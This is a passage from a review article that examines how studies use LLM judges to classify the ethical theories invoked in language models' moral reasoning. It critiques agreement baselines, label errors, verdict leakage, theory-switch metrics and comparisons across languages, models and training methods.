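| 20/20/20/20/20, without reading the text | 0.94 | undefined |
| 30/25/15/10/20, with a different dominant theory | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 15/10/25/20/30, the judge's ranking reversed | 0.78 | −1.00 |

The first rater scores 0.94 without doing any work. The third disagrees with the judge as much as possible about which theories matter most and still gets 0.78. An even guess also scores well on more typical steps. For a split of 35/25/20/10/10, whose top score equals the median, it would reach 0.90, which is above the human average of 0.859. That does not prove that the judge did worse than guessing, because the annotators may have used more uneven splits. But without knowing what an even split would have scored on the same steps, we can't tell much from 0.859 about whether people would choose the same dominant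 theory. Huang and colleagues call the agreement moderate.

In a second, more reassuring check, Huang and colleagues told three models to reason by one assigned theory in 90 scenarios, and the judge scored the results. The assigned theory scored highest in at least 99.6% of responses for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and in about 94% for contractualism and contractarianism. So the judge can recognize each theory when a text is devoted to it, but ordinary reasoning is harder to score because it mixes theories and seldom names them. Utilitarian texts received an average of 76.5 points for their own theory, while deontological texts received 60.5. The models may have mixed more considerations into their deontological arguments, or the judge may give such arguments less credit. If the judge does give them less credit, ordinary traces will look somewhat less deontological than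 they are.

### Labels that contradict the reasoning

Individual responses can have problems that are not visible in the averages. In one example that Samway and colleagues print, a model had to choose between saving five men and five homeless people. It wrote that a random choice would be the least biased, but that it might be slightly better to save the group with the higher social standing. It then chose the homeless people. The labels for this response were "PickRandomly; SaveTheUnderprivileged".

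The second label is the opposite of what the model wrote. The model had to answer "A" or "B" and may have picked the wrong letter, or its reasoning may not have influenced the choice. Either way, the label is supposed to describe the reasoning. Under the published procedure, the judge was not given the decision, so it may have inferred that an argument about homeless people would favor them. The model's stated reason for preferring the higher-status group was to minimize "potential societal disruption", which is an outcome. A consequentialist label in second place would have made the gap −0.33 instead of −1.

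In another response, the model had to choose between an elderly woman and an elderly man. It listed future contributions and dependents as things that could matter, wrote that it had no information about either, and suggested choosing at random or by some neutral factor. It then chose the woman because society has tended to put women first. The judge's labels were Max Future Contribution and Max Dependents, for a gap of +1, although neither consideration supported the decision.

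The judge did not always include considerations that a model had set aside. A third response favored five doctors over five homeless people because of the doctors' value to public health, while stating that the homeless people's lives were equally valuable. The judge labeled this response only Max Future Contribution. If it had listed everything the text mentioned, it would have added Egalitarianism, and the gap would have fallen from +1 to +0.33. The prompt asks which considerations are "present" in the reasoning, but does not explain how to treat those that a model raises and then abandons or overrides.

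Poor definitions can also cause a judge to mislabel a step. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify the last step of 1,799 traces, and contractualism was the most common result at 35.5%. But the prompt defined contractualism as giving priority to relationships, empathy and the protection of vulnerable people. They acknowledge that this is much closer to care ethics than to Scanlon's test of principles that no one could reasonably reject. For the main study they used definitions tied to particular philosophers, but some of the resulting scores are still odd. When Llama-3.3-70B suggested that someone was rushing in order to keep up with a friend, the judge gave contractarianism 50 points. Contractarians start from self-interest, but their theory also requires an agreement, which the step does not mention.

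### When the trace gives away the verdict

To test whether a model's reasons predict its decision, researchers need labels that depend on the reasons alone. Withholding the decision from the judge is sensible but often isn't enough, because the reasoning already includes the decision. One sample response from Samway and colleagues ends its reasoning with "Therefore, the car should save the group of 3 people," and most of the others also name the preferred person or group before the decision line. The traces from Huang and colleagues include a decision by design, since the fourth step asks for a final moral judgment.

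A judge that reads such a sentence can infer the model's reasoning from its choice. If the model ends its trace by choosing to save the larger group, Max Number of Lives is a plausible label even if the model never explained why numbers matter. The descriptions in MoralLens make this inference easier, because nearly all of them begin with "Prioritize" and specify who or what should come first. A choice to save a homeless person fits the description of Save the Underprivileged, whatever the model's reasons were.

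Suppose a judge assigned the label Max Number of Lives whenever a trace ended by saving the larger group. Models that saved the larger group more often would then get that label more often, and their reasoning would appear to predict the verdict almost perfectly, even if the rest of every trace were nonsense. Nobody knows how much the verdicts influence the published labels in this way, but researchers could measure it. They could remove every sentence that reveals the choice and have the judge label what is left. They could reverse only the final sentence, so that the same reasons lead to the other group, and see whether the labels change. They could also give the judge only the scenario and the verdict. If it could guess most of the labels from those, the labels would contain little information about the reasoning.

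### Checks for a scoring procedure

Human raters should label a sample of every kind of text that a study compares. If the main finding is a difference between reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations, the sample needs plenty of both, because a judge that is less accurate on one of them could create that difference by itself. At least two people should rate each text, and some of the raters should know moral philosophy. The study should report how often the judge assigns a consideration to the wrong theory, since those errors change the measured difference.

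Agreement figures also need a baseline. For divided points, this could be the similarity that an even split would achieve, along with how often the judge and the human raters choose the same dominant theory. For labels, it could be the F1 score of a program that always gives the most common answer. Repeating the classification with the same judge is not a substitute. In the pilot study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini classified each step three times and gave the same answer all three times in at least 95% of cases, but every run used the misleading definition of contractualism. A judge from a different developer would be a better test, as long as it receives a sound definition.

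The instructions should let a judge answer "none" or "tied", and should ask the judge to separate reasons that a model acts on from those it only mentions or rejects. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* makes a similar distinction in its coding of medical triage. Researchers should also recalculate their main results with different weights. If a model's gap changes from positive to negative when the second label counts as much as the first, they should not describe the model as leaning toward either theory.

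Finally, the judge should not be shown the answer that a check is meant to confirm, and it should be given the right text. Huang and colleagues had their judge rate the coherence of whole traces, and compared its ratings with scores from a formula that rewards keeping to one theory. The correlation was 0.961, but they had given the judge each step's theory label and told it to give lower ratings to traces that switched theories, so they do not count the result as independent validation. An earlier version of the comparison found a correlation of only 0.715, because a bookkeeping error had combined two models' traces into one text for 61 scenarios and put the wrong model's name on 30 other items. The corrected version drops the 61 combined texts and six duplicates, leaving 113 of the original 180 items, and matches each rating to the right model.

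## Which theories models invoke, and in which dilemmas

On average, models deciding whom a self-driving car should save appeal to consequentialism and deontology about equally. In the reasoning that models wrote before their verdicts, Samway and colleagues found a mean consequentialist-deontological gap of +0.05 on a scale from −1 to +1. This means about 53% of the weighted considerations were consequentialist. The average doesn't support their abstract's claim that such reasoning tends to favor deontological principles. But the balance varies so much between dilemmas that the average is a poor predictor for any one of them.

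### Equal and unequal groups

Every model invoked more deontological considerations in dilemmas with equal groups (such as one girl against one elderly woman) than in dilemmas with unequal groups (such as one girl against five elderly women). When the groups are unequal, a model can appeal to the number of lives, the most obvious consequentialist reason on the MoralLens list.

Samway and colleagues conclude that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation. They may be right, but the labels would produce the same pattern for a model that always applied the same theory. For example, a program designed only to save as many lives as possible would save five people over one because five is more, for a gap of +1. With one person on each side, it would pick at random, which the list counts as deontological, for a gap of −1. It would therefore show the largest possible difference between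 the two kinds of dilemma while following a single theory.

Conflicting reasons would be better evidence than average gaps that a model has changed theories. Suppose a model refused to choose between a doctor and a homeless man because nobody can weigh one human life against another, then saved five people over one because five lives outweigh one. Those answers would be hard to reconcile under one theory. Average gaps cannot reveal such conflicts, so someone would have to read and compare the model's responses to both dilemmas.

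### Capability

To see whether more capable models reason differently, Samway and colleagues compared the gap with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Across the 30 models with a published score, the correlation was weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation between models, and was not statistically significant (r = −0.233, p = 0.216).

The overall figure combines two opposite trends. As models' MMLU scores rise, their reasoning becomes more deontological in equal dilemmas and more consequentialist in unequal ones. Samway and colleagues support this with a t-test (t = −13.479, p < 0.001), but a t-test normally compares two averages. The result is good evidence that reasoning differs between the two kinds of dilemma. To show that the difference grows with capability, they would need to compare the slopes of the two trends. They plot the trends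 but do not appear to test whether the slopes differ.

If the trends are real, the life-counting program suggests a simple explanation. More capable models also save the larger group more often, so they may just be more consistent about counting lives when the groups differ in size and treating people alike when they don't. When the groups are equal, a weaker model might instead guess who would contribute more to society, which would be labeled consequentialist reasoning.

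Smaller models were more consequentialist than larger models from the same family. For example, Mistral Nemo was more consequentialist than Mistral Large, GPT-4.1 nano more than GPT-4.1, and Gemma 3 4B more than Gemma 3 27B. Samway and colleagues suggest that smaller models may receive less safety training, but they have no measure of how much each model received. All 30 models predate mid-2025, so the trends may not extend to current models.

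### Age, gender, status and fitness

The balance of theories also depends on how the people at risk differ. For each kind of difference, the table gives the average gap before the verdict and the share of consequentialist considerations that gap implies.

| Difference between the groups | Gap | Consequentialist share |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.364 | 68% |
| Fitness | +0.028 | 51% |
| Social status | −0.042 | 48% |
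| Gender | −0.143 | 43% |

At one extreme of the printed responses, a model choosing between four boys and four elderly men called for "a utilitarian calculation" and favored the boys because they probably had more years to live. The judge labeled this response Max Life Length. At the other, a model choosing between a man and a woman wrote that it had no moral basis for preferring either and had to choose at random. The judge labeled that response Pick Randomly and Egalitarianism.

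Samway and colleagues suggest that people often discuss age in terms of life expectancy and social contribution, and gender in terms of fairness and discrimination. Models trained on human writing could easily pick up both habits. The list of considerations probably adds to the difference, because it has a consequentialist label for living longer but nothing similar for gender. When one man and one woman are at risk, a model's reasoning can hardly be given a consequentialist label unless the model assumes some further difference between them.

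The age dilemmas also determine whether the overall average is positive or negative. The four gaps in the table average +0.05, but without age the average is −0.05. A study with fewer children and elderly people in its dilemmas could therefore have found that the same models lean slightly toward deontology.

### What training changes

Samway and colleagues compared six models trained to deliberate before answering with the most similar ordinary models they could find. The gap rose in five of the six pairs.

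| Ordinary model | Gap | Reasoning model | Gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.08 | R1 Llama 8B | 0.26 | +0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.09 | QwQ 32B | 0.18 | +0.27 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.23 | Qwen 3 32B, thinking on | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Qwen 3 30B | −0.04 | Qwen 3 30B, thinking on | 0.13 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.12 | R1 Llama 70B | −0.09 | +0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.09 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

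The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041), and it depends heavily on individual pairs. Without the Llama 8B pair, the same test on the published changes gives a p-value of about 0.10. If reasoning training had no effect, a split at least as lopsided as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. The six pairs are also not fully independent, because the two R1 Llama models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1.

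The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because Samway and colleagues told the ordinary models to think step by step but asked the reasoning models only for a decision. The two Qwen 3 pairs each compare the same model with its thinking mode on and off, so they measure the effect of deliberating rather than of training for it. A rise in the gap also doesn't make a model consequentialist overall, since two of the five models whose gap rose, Qwen 3 32B and R1 Llama 70B, were still at or slightly below zero.

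Preference tuning seemed to have the opposite effect. Developers often train a model first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The second stage here used direct preference optimization. Afterwards, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.15 in OLMo 2 32B, from 0.04 to −0.10 in OLMo 2 13B and from −0.07 to −0.12 in Tülu 3 70B, but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in Instella 3B.

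Four pairs are too few to establish a direction. Even if preference tuning made no difference, at least three of the four would move the same way more than 60% of the time. The three models that became more deontological also all come from the Allen Institute for AI, while the exception, Instella, comes from AMD. Instella is also the smallest model, and Samway and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better able to absorb moral principles. Its size, its training data or chance could each explain the result.

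### Labels that models choose for themselves

All of these results come from dilemmas about car crashes and a list of only two theories. Madur wrote 100 scenarios covering a wider range of cases and let models name their own theory. The scenarios consist of 15 trolley problems, 25 cases based on a psychological theory of moral intuitions, 20 paired paraphrases, 30 cases that vary details such as age, race or religion, and 10 contemporary dilemmas on subjects such as gene editing and autonomous weapons. No panel of ethicists checked them.

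Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B each answered every scenario three times in an instant mode and three times in a thinking mode. Only the provider's reasoning setting changed between the modes, although Gemini's instant mode still allowed minimal reasoning. Of the 3,000 requests, 2,963 produced usable answers. Each answer gave a verdict, a yes-or-no judgment, a confidence rating and a self-label (one of five theories or "other"), followed by a few sentences of reasoning and a one-sentence principle. Because the verdict came first, a self-label in instant mode is a kind of post-hoc explanation.

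Utilitarian and deontological labels made up at least 75% of every model's answers, according to Madur. That figure must be approximate, since GPT-5.5's shares in instant mode (30% utilitarian and 41% deontological) add up to 71%. Gemini leaned furthest toward utilitarianism, with about 59% in both modes. GPT-5.5 leaned furthest toward deontology, at 41–45%. DeepSeek used the deontological label slightly more often than GPT-5.5 did, but used the utilitarian label almost equally often (43% and 46% in instant mode, 48% and 47% in thinking mode).

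Turning on thinking changed these shares by at most about five percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant for any single model. Individual labels changed more often than verdicts. Thinking modes also differ greatly between providers. Claude averaged 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen averaged 2,639, so a small effect in Claude could just mean that it did very little reasoning.

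The choice of dilemma mattered far more in the best-known pair of cases, the trolley and the footbridge. All five models called it permissible to turn the trolley onto one worker and labeled their reasoning utilitarian. On the footbridge, four refused to push the stranger and labeled their reasoning deontological, while Gemini approved of pushing and kept the utilitarian label. Calling the other four either utilitarian or deontological models would be misleading, because the theory they invoked changed with the dilemma.

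A single label can also leave out part of an answer. GPT-5.5 justified turning the trolley partly by saying that the one worker was not being used as a means in the same direct way as in other trolley cases. That is a deontological consideration, but the form allowed only one label, and the answer was labeled "utilitarian". The models may also use familiar labels because they learned them along with the cases. Madur warns that the models had almost certainly seen the classic cases during training, and textbooks often present the switch and the footbridge as a conflict between utilitarianism and deontology.

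Madur compared the self-labels with the cue words in the thinking-mode traces. Among traces that contained any cues, the two agreed 92% of the time for DeepSeek and Qwen, 90% for Gemini, 58% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude. The Claude figure comes from only 25 traces. The high figures may be inflated, because a model that has five theory names in its prompt may well repeat the one it is about to choose. That would count as a match even if the rest of its reasoning followed another theory.

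### Six languages

Farid and colleagues found a stronger utilitarian lean in the reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, when they had Llama-3.3-70B score it for their ten frameworks. Utilitarianism had the largest share in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, at 38% to 56% of the total. In Hindi, deontology had the largest share, at 38%, and care ethics also had a substantial share. Social contract theory stayed between 10% and 14% in every language, and divine command theory never exceeded 3%.

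The prompts make it hard to interpret these percentages as the model's own leanings. Five of the eight test sets come from ETHICS, which has separate parts for utilitarianism, deontology, justice, virtue and commonsense morality. The printed prompt for the utilitarian part describes the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics and instructs it to choose the action with the best overall well-being. The virtue prompt instructs it to judge according to the principles of virtue ethics. A model that follows these instructions will invoke the theories they name, so the overall percentages partly reflect the mix of test questions.

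The difference between Hindi and the other languages is harder to attribute to that mix, because the test sets were the same in all six languages. Farid and colleagues think the difference broadly fits earlier research on the importance of duty and community in South Asia. But the judge was also less accurate in Hindi. Compared with an expert's scores for 20 explanations in each language, its average error was 0.14 in Hindi and 0.07 in English. Because the scores for the ten frameworks add up to 1, an error of 0.14 is large and could change which framework comes first. Qwen's reasoning was also shorter in Hindi, which left less text to classify.

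### Virtue and care

Virtue ethics and care ethics appear much less often than utilitarianism and deontology in Madur's data. The published shares for those two leading theories leave only about 5% for virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualism and "other" combined for DeepSeek in thinking mode, and about 29% for GPT-5.5 in instant mode. The ten answers that Madur prints with their labels are all utilitarian or deontological. The study by Samway and colleagues records no virtue or care ethics because its list of theories has no label for either.

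DeepSeek's answers to Madur's supermarket theft dilemma suggest that care-based reasons are likely to appear when someone depends on the person acting. The thief is an unemployed parent with hungry children, a working-class parent whose paycheck is late, or a middle-class professional who simply doesn't pay. DeepSeek judged both parents' thefts permissible and wrote about their duty to care for vulnerable children. In the professional's version, where nobody depends on the thief, it judged the theft impermissible and appealed to Kant's categorical imperative, property rights and the duty to follow just laws.

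Most of the dilemmas in this research involve no one who depends on the decision-maker. In the self-driving car dilemmas, the potential victims are strangers to each other and to whoever programs the car. Trolley problems usually don't describe the workers or their families. Virtue ethics is even harder to apply to the crash dilemmas, since a car with failed brakes has no character to assess. The usual question, whether an act is permissible, also suits theories about acts better than a theory about what kind of person to be.

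One study gives some support to the idea that models show less concern for care when a dilemma is described in little detail. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented six models with conflicts between care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. When the models read short texts, their priorities were fairly balanced. When they decided from a picture of the scene or a detailed description of that picture, most gave notably more priority to care and loyalty. However, Yang and colleagues studied the models' choices and did not classify their reasons. "Care" in their study also includes sparing strangers from harm, which a utilitarian would favor as well.

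Several studies score models' reasons using that broader sense of care, which comes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the intuitions behind people's moral judgments. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), for example, counts words associated with each moral foundation. Longer answers tend to contain more of these words, so the study repeats its analysis with a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to express each foundation, and finds consistent patterns. But under either method, a high care score could come from "fewer people will be hurt" as easily as from "she is my sister".

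The list of labels a study uses can also make care ethics seem rare. The five theories that Huang and colleagues use do not include it, so reasoning about relationships and need has to go under another label. Farid and colleagues do include it, and they found it as a steady secondary theme in every language, although the prompts they print name utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics but not care ethics.

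Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave people and models the same 500 items from ETHICS and the same list of principles to find out whether models neglect some kinds of reason. The ten principles are harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, reparation, beneficence, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect. The list derives from W. D. Ross, who thought that we have several basic duties, none of which always overrides the others. Respondents who judged an action wrong could mark more than one principle.

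Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88–89% of final judgments. Their reasons overlapped much less. Machidon and colleagues measured this with Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles two annotators both marked divided by the number that either marked. If a person marks harm and promise-keeping while a model marks harm and respect, the overlap is 1/3. The averages for commonsense cases were:

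| Who is compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Human annotators with each other | 0.420 |
| The three leading models with each other | 0.687 |
| Humans with models, including smaller open ones | 0.350 |

Humans' and models' reasons overlapped only slightly less than different humans' reasons did. The bigger difference was that the models' reasons overlapped more with each other than humans' reasons did. The pattern was the same in cases about excuses for not doing one's duty, where the overlap was 0.265 among humans, 0.478 among the leading models and 0.235 between humans and models. People who consult several leading models about a moral problem may therefore hear a narrower range of reasons than they would from several friends.

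The list distinguishes between breaking a promise, failing to repay a kindness and showing disrespect, all of which a simpler scheme would label "deontological". It can't show how often models neglect care or virtue, because it includes neither. Gratitude and promise-keeping concern particular relationships, and self-improvement concerns character, but a care ethicist or virtue ethicist would find these categories insufficient. Repeating the experiment with care and virtue added would help to show how much of the result comes from the models and how much from the list.

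### Skill and preference

Models might also invoke a theory rarely because they reason badly with it. *MoReBench* tests this kind of skill by assigning a theory and grading the reasoning against criteria from experts, who weighted each one by importance. To get the maximum score of 100, a response must do everything the experts wanted and avoid everything they warned against.

| Assigned theory | Average of 14 models | Lowest and highest model |
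|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | |
| Benthamite utilitarianism | 64.8 | |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | 27.9 to 74.7 |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7 | 27.3 to 72.2 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | | 41.3 to 72.0 |

Kantian and utilitarian reasoning scored significantly higher than virtue-based and contractarian reasoning (p < 0.001 in each comparison). The researchers suggest that the academic literature may contain more of the first two theories, or that training on human preferences may favor them indirectly. They did not test either explanation.

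The average for virtue ethics may be lower because its scenarios were more difficult or the experts who wrote its criteria were more demanding, rather than because the theory is harder for models. Each theory had its own 30 scenarios and its own criteria. The statistical analysis adjusted for some models being better than others overall, but not for differences between the sets of scenarios. Having experts write criteria for all five theories on the same scenarios would remove those differences.

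Scores on virtue ethics differ among models by much more than the seven or eight points between the averages. Qwen3-235B scored 74.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9. Some of that difference may arise because closed models such as Gemini usually provide only a summary of their traces for grading. Even so, Qwen's score shows that a model can do somewhat better with virtue ethics than the average model does with Kant or Bentham.

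*MoReBench* describes the uneven averages as "partiality" toward particular theories, but a model can score high on a theory when told to use it without preferring that theory. For example, a model could score 75 when told to reason like Aristotle and never mention character without that instruction. It could also favor utilitarian reasons in its own answers but apply the theory poorly, for instance by considering only the person who asked. Madur's self-labels are closer to a measure of preference because the models could choose any of the six options.

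The two kinds of evidence can still be useful together. If a model scores well when assigned virtue ethics, as Qwen3-235B does, but seldom mentions character in its own answers, the reason is probably not that it can't apply the theory.

*MoReBench* has no score for care ethics, but two recent studies assign the theory to models. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) pairs each dilemma with one of five theories, including care and virtue, and tells the model to resolve it strictly through that theory. *OMIT the Action* (2026) gives more detailed instructions. A model acting as a care ethicist must attend to concrete relationships, dependencies and the needs of vulnerable people, and must not use total welfare, universal rules, individual virtues or hypothetical contracts as primary reasons. A model acting as a virtue ethicist must ask what a person with courage, temperance, justice and practical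 wisdom would do.

Because these prompts tell models to reason as care ethicists, care-based reasoning in the responses is evidence of skill or obedience, not preference. The prompts could help measure preference if researchers also gave the same models the same dilemmas without naming a theory. For example, a dilemma might ask what a daughter should do about her sick father. If a model wrote well about his dependence on her when told to reason as a care ethicist, but ignored it when given only the dilemma, it would have the skill but not the inclination to use it. A model that ignored his dependence under both prompts would lack the skill.

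## Changes of theory within one trace

Huang and colleagues scored each step of a trace separately, because overall shares don't show whether a model changes theory within a trace. A model whose reasoning is half deontological might argue from duty in half its traces, or it might begin every trace with a duty and end by weighing harms and benefits.

The 1,200 scenarios came from three benchmarks, 400 from each. In Moral Stories, the model reads about a situation and picks the better of two possible actions. In ETHICS, it makes a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether an excuse is reasonable. In Social Chemistry 101, it rates everyday behavior on a five-point scale. GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B worked through the scenarios in the four prescribed steps and produced 3,596 usable traces. The judge model divided points among the ethical theories for each step, and the theory with the most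 points counted as dominant.

These traces are more like filled-in templates than free deliberation. GPT-5 also normally produces hidden reasoning before its reply, so its four steps may present a decision already reached in that reasoning.

### Switch rate and entropy

A four-step trace has three transitions at which the dominant theory can change. If the dominant theories are duty, duty, outcomes and duty, the theory changes at two of the three transitions, so the switch rate is 2/3, or 0.67. A four-step trace can only have a switch rate of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

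Entropy measures how evenly the points are spread over the whole trace:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅)

Each p is one theory's average share of the points across the four steps. Entropy is 0 when one theory gets all the points and highest, at about 1.61, when all five get equal shares.

| Model | Mean switch rate | Traces with one dominant theory throughout | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
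| GPT-5 | 0.577 | 17.8% | 1.517 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.567 | 17.7% | 1.500 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.554 | 16.4% | 1.509 |

The dominant theory changed at slightly more than half of all transitions, but individual traces varied a lot. Llama kept one theory in 17.7% of its traces, switched twice in 42.7%, and switched at every transition in 22.5%.

Entropy is a much weaker measure of switching. If every step of a trace scored 35/25/20/10/10, the entropy would be high (1.50) even though the switch rate would be 0. In the actual data, traces with one dominant theory averaged about 90% of the maximum entropy, compared with about 95% for traces that switched at every transition. A judge that scattered its points at random would also produce high entropy, so the observed values of 93–94% of the maximum do not by themselves rule out random noise, although Huang and colleagues take them as a sign of genuine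 engagement with several theories.

### The question each step asks

The table shows which theory had the highest average score at each step.

| Step | GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the key moral issue | deontology, 27.3 | virtue ethics, 24.5 | deontology, 23.9 |
| 2. Consider intentions and context | deontology, 23.5 | virtue ethics, 27.4 | virtue ethics, 26.4 |
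| 3. Evaluate from multiple perspectives | utilitarianism, 28.2 | utilitarianism, 28.4 | utilitarianism, 28.7 |
| 4. Integrate into a final judgment | deontology, 28.2 | virtue ethics, 25.1 | utilitarianism, 24.6 |

Utilitarianism leads at step 3 in all three models on all three benchmarks. In Llama, virtue ethics leads at the other three steps.

The instructions could produce much of this pattern. Huang and colleagues suspect that the words "multiple perspectives" encourage models to weigh costs and benefits, and the prompt's history makes such an influence more likely. An earlier version let models choose their own number of steps, but included a sample answer whose third step was "Evaluate consequences and harms". Models often copied the sample, and 261 of GPT-4o's 280 four-step responses reused the sample's first three labels. Huang and colleagues then grouped the labels that models had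 written and reworded the groups in neutral language to make the final four steps. Because the third step was originally about consequences, models may still discuss them there.

Step 2 has a similar problem, since a question about intentions is likely to prompt remarks on character. When Huang and colleagues rescored the traces with broader categories, including care ethics, all three models led with deontology at step 1, virtue ethics at step 2 and consequentialism at step 3. Llama had seemed to favor virtue ethics more widely, but after the rescoring it did so only at the step that asks about intentions. A model with no tendency to change theories could produce this sequence by answering the questions in order. Swapping the instructions for steps 2 and 3 would be a simple test. If consequentialism then led at step 2, the instruction would be the likely cause.

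The scores also depend on what the scenario is about. In all three models, items from the deontology part of ETHICS most often ended with deontology dominant, and items from the virtue part most often ended with virtue ethics dominant.

### Switches between near-equals

If the dominant theory at each step were an independent random choice among the five, the switch rate between consecutive steps would be 0.8, and all four steps would agree in only 0.8% of traces. The models switched less often than this and kept to one theory in about 20 times as many traces.

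Five equally likely theories is an unrealistic baseline, however. Of the 621 traces with one dominant theory, 28 were contractualist and none were contractarian. With fewer theories in play, chance produces results closer to the real ones:

| Random choice among | Switch rate | Traces with one dominant theory |
|---|---|---|
| five theories | 0.80 | 0.8% |
| three theories | 0.67 | 3.7% |
| two theories | 0.50 | 12.5% |
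| *Observed in the three models* | *0.55–0.58* | *16.4–17.8%* |

The two-theory row could come from a model whose mix of reasons never changes. If every step gave equal weight to duty and outcomes, and the judge put one or the other slightly ahead by chance, the dominant theory would change at half the transitions.

Close scores make such accidental switches likely, because a small error can change which theory leads. In the 18 traces that Huang and colleagues print, the top two theories are within five points of each other in 43 of the 72 steps, including 12 ties. The leading averages in the table of steps, roughly 24 to 29 points, are also not far above the 20 that an even split would give, though they understate the top score in a typical step because different theories lead in different scenarios.

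One of those ties is the even split in Qwen's trace about the Hershey's chocolate. Counting it as contractualism, the leading theory in the steps before and after, would have lowered the trace's switch rate from 1 to 0.33.

Scoring error is unlikely to explain all the switches. When Huang and colleagues told models to reason by utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics alone, the judge found switch rates of only 0.06 to 0.11, so it can evidently label a text consistently when the text is plainly about one theory. But the assigned theory scored 60 points or more in those texts, and ordinary steps rarely have such a clear leader. Random error also wouldn't put utilitarianism ahead at the same step in three different models. Some of the switches are probably real changes of subject that the form encourages, and others are near-ties. Counting a switch only when the new theory leads by at least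 ten points would give a better estimate of how many there are of each.

### Agreement with the benchmarks

Huang and colleagues found no clear evidence that switching traces reach worse verdicts, as they might if switching were a sign of confusion. They compared the models' verdicts with the benchmarks' labels, which they treat as correct answers. Traces with one dominant theory matched the label 63.8% of the time, and traces that switched at every transition matched it 61.8% of the time. This difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +6.7 percentage points). For Llama, switching traces matched the label more often, by about two points.

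GPT-5 seems to be the exception, because its single-theory traces were ahead by 6.7 points. Separating the benchmarks removes that advantage:

| GPT-5's agreement with the label | One theory throughout | Switch at every transition |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| ETHICS | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| Social Chemistry 101 | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| All three combined | 73.6% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 almost always matches the label on Moral Stories, where the two actions are written so that one is clearly better. It also keeps to one theory more often there, in 24% of traces compared with 14–16% on the other benchmarks. Its single-theory traces therefore include a larger share of easy questions. Traces that switched theories matched the labels at least as often as single-theory traces in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. These results do not provide good evidence that either keeping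 to one theory or switching helps a model agree with the labels.

### Changed judgments under persuasion

The link with persuasion is stronger. Huang and colleagues selected 40 traces from Llama and Qwen, half with one dominant theory and half that switched between theories. They then challenged the model's judgment on each scenario with three arguments, for 120 trace-argument pairs in total. One argument used invented statistics about overall welfare, one appealed to an invented consensus among ethicists at famous universities, and one emphasized the suffering of the people affected. The table shows how often the model then reported that its judgment had changed.

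| Argument | One theory throughout | Switching |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics about welfare | 40% | 80% |
| Expert consensus | 95% | 100% |
| Suffering | 70% | 85% |
| All 120 pairs | 68.3% | 88.3% |

The overall difference is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but that test treats the 120 pairs as independent, even though each trace supplied three of them. Testing the welfare argument alone avoids this problem because each trace appears only once. Judgments changed in 8 of 20 traces in one group and 16 of 20 in the other (p = 0.024), but this result would narrowly lose significance after a standard correction for the three such comparisons. The expert argument changed the judgment nearly every time, so it could show little difference between the groups. A reported change could also be a small modification rather than a reversal.

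Even if the difference is real, the scenario may explain it better than the switching does. A scenario with good reasons on both sides is likely to lead a model to invoke several theories and to make its verdict easy to overturn. Huang and colleagues suggest that easy scenarios explain the small overall link between steady theories and accuracy, and the difficulty of the scenarios could also explain the difference here. To check, they could generate many traces for each scenario and compare traces that switch theories with traces that don't for the same scenario.

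### Whether readers notice

The three research assistants who checked the judge's point splits also rated the coherence of whole traces from 0 to 100, giving 90 ratings in all. The average ratings were nearly the same for traces with one dominant theory (81.2), traces that switched theories and returned (81.3), and traces that switched most (81.2).

This could mean that changes of theory don't bother readers, or that the raters weren't distinguishing much between traces. Of the 90 ratings, 35 were exactly 80. Under the instructions on the rating form, a trace with three or more switches should score between 20 and 50, but no rating of such a trace fell in that range. The form also didn't label the theory at each step, so the raters had to identify the switches themselves. Huang and colleagues conclude that the ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

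In a separate task, the assistants did see the labels, and judged whether each change of theory was logically justified. They said yes in 94.4% of 90 judgments. On the same task, by contrast, the judge model's average score for justified switches was about 0.19 out of 1. Even that average is inflated, because traces with no switches, which make up 16–18% of the total, automatically received 1. The traces that did switch must have averaged only about 0.01 to 0.03.

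The two measures can't both be right. The judge's near-total rejection is hard to believe, since moving from what someone intended to the harm they caused is an ordinary way to think about a case. But the human standard may have been too easy to meet, because two sensible remarks about the same situation seldom look illogical side by side.

### Deliberation or loose assembly

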